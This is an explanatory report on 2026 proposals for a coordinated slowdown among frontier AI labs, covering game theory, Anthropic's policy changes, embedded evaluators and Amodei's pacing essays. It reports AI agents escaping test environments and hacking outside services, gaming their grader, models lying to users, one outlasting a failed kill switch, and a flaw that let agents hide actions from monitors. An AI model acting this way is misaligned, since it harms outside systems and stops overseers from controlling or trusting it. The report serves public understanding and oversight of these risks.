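# Proposals for a joint slowdown among frontier AI labs, and the talks on an industry safety standards body

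## Why a lab finds it hard to slow down alone

In a joint slowdown, several competing companies slow their AI development, each on condition that the others do the same. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported something like this and argued that one company can slow down only a little by itself. Around the same time, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began private talks on a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A standards body writes common technical rules and may test or certify compliance with them. Both ideas respond to the same problem. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and if they carry on, the danger it was worried about may arrive anyway.

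### The companies and the terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's lab under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk's xAI (which some press reports now call SpaceXAI) also build models at or near this level.

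People use "slowing down" to describe different arrangements. In a unilateral pause, one company halts or delays its own training, testing or release. It needs nobody else's consent and can end the pause whenever it likes. A joint slowdown depends on an agreement, so the labs need a way to check that the others are keeping to it, and an agreement between competitors to hold back may conflict with antitrust law. A legal limit is a rule that a government imposes on every company in its jurisdiction and enforces with penalties.

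The labs use the word "pacing" to mean keeping capability gains slow enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as labs giving themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable safety bar, either by choice or because they have to. Her description sets no fixed length for this.

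### A two-lab example

A small table shows the competitive problem. Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for each lab, all things considered.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

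If lab B slows, lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise does not change the result, because a lab that expects its rival to keep the promise still gains by breaking it. A penalty can change the result. Suppose the two labs sign an agreement under which any lab that races loses some amount. If the penalty is larger than 1, a lab whose rival slows does better to slow as well, since it would now get less than 3 by racing. Mutual slowing is then stable, though each lab still has to trust the other to slow. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing. Only a penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice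 whatever the rival does.

If there is no penalty, but a lab that races while its rival slows gets 2.5 instead of 4, the labs' incentives change. Lab A now prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 0). This gives two stable outcomes, both slow or both race, and which one the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a lab should slow if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to slow. The labs need good evidence about each other but no punishment, so verification may be enough.

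Much of the disagreement over joint slowdowns is about which of these two situations the labs are in. Someone who thinks a lead in AI turns into lasting dominance will put the prize for racing alone at 4 or higher. Someone who thinks the winner may lose control of what it has built, or would face a furious public and government after an accident, will put it lower. The example also leaves out that there are more than two labs, some of them in China, and that people outside the labs carry part of the risk but have no say in the decision. The labs also face this choice repeatedly, which normally helps cooperation because a lab that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate tomorrow. Repetition helps less if one round might settle everything, as some people in the labs expect to happen with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems.

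The leading labs could in theory slow their models at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted. But competition between them drove many of the advances in those models, and the White House does not want to lose the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been preparing share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

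### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To avoid such a race, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI did not specify who would judge the other project's values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

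OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's new statement of principles, from April 2026, has no such clause (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That is closer to a joint slowdown than to stepping aside, but OpenAI doesn't specify what would trigger it. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

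In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the first prominent call for all labs to stop at once, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No major lab adopted the proposal. Altman objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI that July.

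The labs began to cooperate on narrower matters. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum has no authority over how fast its members develop AI. In May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, most of the industry had pledged to pause unilaterally if necessary, but each company set its own threshold and nobody had the power to enforce it.

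### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic was the first company to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put safeguards in place in time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that a model may pass only if stated safeguards are in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

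Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the rest went ahead without them (the bottom-left and top-right corners of the table), the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems in the announcement that went with the policy. Its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. A company that is unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold has a weak case for asking others to stop. The political climate in Washington had turned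 against regulation. Some safeguards also looked impossible for any single company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged its strictest standard for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) "currently not possible".

The remaining pledge is conditional. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads, and that no competitor will soon have a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, it will delay as long as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with models that capable have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The second promise matches how a lab would behave in the milder version of the two-lab example, where slowing down is worthwhile as long as the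 others slow down too. It also shares that version's weakness, since Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than most readers thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not follow. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker ones and adds more if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

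They see a loss in this, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. A report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies release will not have the same effect. On balance they still favour the change, because Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had honoured the pledge, and would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models if it had kept the pledge and used the footnote. They would rather Anthropic were honest about its limits, but they add that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as he put it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever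 it sees fit, even when the policy does not require it.

### The incidents and pauses of July to September 2026

Within months, both companies used that freedom. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. The agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

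OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work case by case. It also halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When the company described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

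A second worry, about hacking ability, overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI delayed Astra, a forthcoming model, because it might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had slowed one of its own models over such concerns before. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed the Critical rating, judged the company's safeguards sufficient and announced that the model would be available soon. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and was holding back only some smaller experimental runs. As evidence of progress, it reported a test that it had designed and run itself. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs,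 while Astra never did.

Anthropic also reported, on 30 July, three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a contractor's misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both episodes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. Anthropic also switched off its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 1 September, though some high-risk environments were still off. Meanwhile Anthropic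 released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, fairly concluded that both companies had paused only the parts of their work that they could not trust.

OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September it suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on that date an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously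 unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. On 28 September it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that had proved adept at lying to users in testing, although GPT-6 Astra was already out.

Outsiders could confirm only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also described a pilot review in which two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

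These pauses show that a lab can stop alone, at least for days or weeks and at some expense. They are a poor test of the two-lab problem, though. Both companies were repairing failures that had already harmed outsiders, so carrying on unchanged would have hurt them whatever their rivals did. Their August pauses also overlapped, which limited how far either could get ahead of the other, even without an agreement. And each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. How long such efforts last depends partly on market pressure, as Axios observed in August. Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model.

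## Amodei's September 2026 plan and how the other labs answered

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's separate pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for a wider slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps to achieve this. The heads of three rival labs soon voiced support, but only Sam Altman promised a specific action.

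### The argument

Amodei's first premise is that AI now speeds up AI development. He writes that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are getting better at helping to build their successors. He sees this early form of recursive self-improvement starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. If nobody restrains it, he thinks AI could advance faster than people can understand and control. The supporting accounts he links to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers have to take the companies' word for much of this.

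The second premise is that safety work has fallen behind. Amodei cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. They did little economic damage, but he argues that a more capable group, just as far from pursuing what its developers intended, could do catastrophic harm. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, and he doesn't show how he reached it. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too, so he asks every frontier company to act as if the attack had been its own.

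Neither premise would justify slowing down unless labs had a good use for the time. Amodei thinks this was the flaw in the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can observe the failures they want to prevent. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to run the company's operations more carefully, test models for longer, and study what happens inside them, which is called interpretability.

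The slowdown required depends on how far away the critical levels are. If labs would reach them in two years at the present pace, a one-year delay means cutting the average pace by a third, and a two-year delay means halving it. Either would be a large change for companies that compete on every release, though Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

A lab that delays its next model also delays the help that model would have given its safety researchers. Amodei's case therefore depends on how much those researchers can still learn from current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a delay does little harm to safety research. But an extra year with current models is worth less if the hardest problems only appear in stronger ones.

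### The three steps

Amodei's first proposal is that each frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what other companies did, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

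Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, including relief from antitrust law. Because legislation is slow, Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

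He does not insist on this order, but the second step depends heavily on the first. Embedded evaluators could provide the evidence about rivals that labs lack in the milder version of the two-lab example. They impose no penalty, though, so they can't help much if a lab still gains more by racing alone than by slowing down together. To verify a slowdown, someone would need to track how much computing power goes into training and how quickly the lab's unreleased models improve, since confirming that a lab follows its own safety rules does not show that it is slowing down.

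### Endorsements and commitments

Altman answered on social media that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. Altman put more weight on what a company can do now, whereas Amodei had stressed that some of the most useful coordination needs the government's help.

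Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Hassabis's support for common standards was unsurprising, since he had proposed his own plan for a US standards body in July.

Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first worry, because a lab could still use a powerful private model to build the next one. Nor would it do much about incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. Musk also suggested that rival labs test each other's models.

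Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed, arguing that labs already have good reason to move safely and so don't need to coordinate. In the two-lab example, his argument implies that racing recklessly benefits a lab less than it appears to, since a lab that causes an accident loses customers and invites lawsuits and regulation. The summer's pauses give him some support, though both companies acted only after their models had broken into other people's systems. Self-interest also gives a company reason to prevent only the harm it would bear itself. If an accident could cost outsiders far more than the developer could ever pay, even a developer that is careful by its own standards will take more risk than those outsiders would accept.

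| | Position in September 2026 | Specific commitment in that reply |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Capability gains must slow, with coordination among labs and governments | Embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Agrees on pacing and welcomes federal standards | Embedded evaluators, matching Anthropic |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Supports the proposal | None |
| Musk (xAI) | Agrees, but expects research to continue; suggests that labs test each other's models | None |
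| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Labs already have reason to be safe, so coordination is unnecessary | None |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Nobody in the table, including Amodei, committed to a specific slower pace. The two commitments they did make were to give outsiders access.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

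Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its release, when training was complete. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why such late testing misses many risks. It notes that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

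Embedded evaluators, with company laptops and badges, can also look for what the companies leave out of their own reports. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, emphasized this point, since a long report can still omit what matters.

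### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and investigates their failures. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Employees may talk to the METR team about other subjects as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.

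METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two have defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This protection is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing and whether METR objected.

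Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

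These terms came out of a negotiation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The conflict between secrecy and disclosure is hard to remove entirely, because the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. The day before Anthropic's post, METR published its own list of what developers should allow, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

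### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI followed on 16 November, the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face incident and others. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

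Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, running into 2027. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to examine the company's monitors too. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

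Several safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the program fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

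The publication rules are tighter too. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a separate rule from Apollo's announcement about what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds the logs. If it finds nothing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

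Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are credible, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right about the access terms, at least for this first phase. Six people with four months and a list of approved contacts can do valuable research, but few employees work under those conditions. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

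OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. None of the four assessments measures how fast OpenAI's capabilities are growing, so Anthropic also could not use the reports to check whether OpenAI was keeping to a joint slowdown.

### Who pays them, and what they cannot do

Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In earlier years it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire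 turned down.

Operational independence is harder to secure than funding. Embedded evaluators can work only while the company gives them access, and both labs chose their own evaluators. No government agency backs the teams, which report to the company and, within the redaction rules, to the public. They can publish their findings but cannot stop a training run or block a release. A company that dislikes the results can decline to renew the arrangement, though this would do some damage to its reputation.

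Amodei compares the scheme to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. But those supervisors represent an authority that can demand documents and impose penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and he thinks such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of large fines. METR's first months at Anthropic can't show whether he is right, because the test will come when METR wants to publish something that seriously damages the company.

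### Labs as each other's testers

Musk's idea of letting rivals test each other would avoid one of these problems. A competitor has the necessary expertise and doesn't need to please the company it is testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a limited form of this.

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. They used the same interfaces as ordinary developers, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed to see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether users could trick them into breaking their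 rules, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed.

Both labs found faults and reported some embarrassing comparisons. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, to be about as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were somewhat easier to trick than o3. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes.

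The exercise showed that two fierce competitors could give each other access to their models and publish criticism of each other. It was much less than embedded evaluation, because neither company saw how the other trained its models or used them internally, and the public already had access to every model involved. The tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results appeared. Each lab also knew its own models better, so small differences in the scores mean little. Cooperation remained fragile, and that same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

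This kind of testing could check whether models meet a common safety standard before release. Verifying a slowdown would require rivals to inspect unreleased models and training plans, the information each lab most wants to keep from the other. Two labs that regularly test each other may also learn to test less strictly. A neutral evaluator such as METR is better placed to inspect the secret material, and rivals could still test the finished models as a second check.

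### Should the leading company set the pace?

Karpf objects mainly to the plan coming from Amodei. He thinks Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and that each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit it. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but he expects the company to revise its principles when they get in its way, and he thinks it is a mistake to let any AI company shape the rules for its own industry.

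Whether a slowdown favours the leading lab depends on whether it slows the pace of development or caps capability. Suppose a rival would need three months at today's pace to reach Anthropic's current level. If every lab halved its pace, the rival would need six months, so Anthropic's lead would last longer. One merit Amodei claims for coordinated pacing is that it would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cap on capability would have the opposite effect, since the followers could catch up while the leader waited.

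Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is weaker. In June, three months before the pacing essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties of all models above a certain amount of computing power. It proposed letting the government block any release, including Anthropic's, that posed unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that worsens the other three. Karpf could answer that Anthropic already does much of the testing such a law would require, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost a smaller competitor. That is a reason to examine the law's details, but the proposal is still for government regulation.

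Karpf's argument about the evaluators is stronger. He says entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay around $400,000 a year, and the best engineers in the industry can earn eight or nine figures. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills and sits in the same office, but earns a fraction of that, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators do earn comparable salaries, he expects the money to come from funders who are also deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

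Anthropic's ban on equity and financial dependence answers part of this, but it concerns only the company's own money. It doesn't exclude donors who have invested in Anthropic or stop evaluators from hoping for a job there. OpenAI's protocol covers conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, the usual remedies when staff move between evaluators and labs. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR's only means of enforcement so far is to embarrass Anthropic.

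Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock listing, whereas OpenAI had put off its own. Karpf observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Some readers took the whole essay for marketing, since a company that warns its product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Alberto mentions this reading but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value and criticise the plan itself. That seems the better approach, because a company can profit from a true warning, and Amodei's motives are not evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development.

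Anthropic's sacrifices are better evidence of how seriously it takes the plan. In his follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits a tension in the company's strategy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible and pressing others to copy them. This works best if Anthropic is ahead, but staying ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can lead by example from second place. If so, the race to the top is a weaker reason for Anthropic to stay ahead than it first appears.

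Karpf would rather see the government set the terms. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. But as of September, President Trump had rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

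## Waiting periods and capability limits: the proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which asks Congress to legislate and outlines a federal law. The essay also proposes a limit on how soon a lab may use a new model to help build the next one. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under either plan, labs could continue development but would have to meet conditions before moving ahead.

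### What Amodei wants the law to require

In September Amodei asked labs to set standards voluntarily while legislation caught up, but he now puts more weight on the law. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that only legislation can make every company comply. His view fits the harsher version of the two-lab example, in which a lab holds back only if it faces a penalty.

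The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They would have to assess a model's risks before training it and again before using it internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Amodei notes that Anthropic's earlier proposals of this kind concerned models on sale, but the attack on Hugging Face began during a lab's own tests.

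Government or licensed private testers would examine the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. They could block releases, as in Amodei's June proposal, but now they could also block internal training. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

Amodei's other two principles deal directly with pace. One is the waiting period, and the other would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. UA.News reports that he also considered limiting the computing power labs use for new capabilities, but prefers thresholds, which a regulatory agency would set.

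*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei wants this law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Obeying it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz criticises much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with him on both points.

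### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for Congress or its rivals. The largest was to delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, whereas the summer's pauses had been for repairs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

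Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that more than 100 others were following, including some of the company's most senior capability leads. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. It also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

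The company also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Researchers may use it for safety and security work from the start. Amodei calls these steps experiments and says the waiting period may get longer.

Much of Anthropic's work continued. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research went on and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The 14-day rule leaves older models available for capability research, and the release pause affects only new models.

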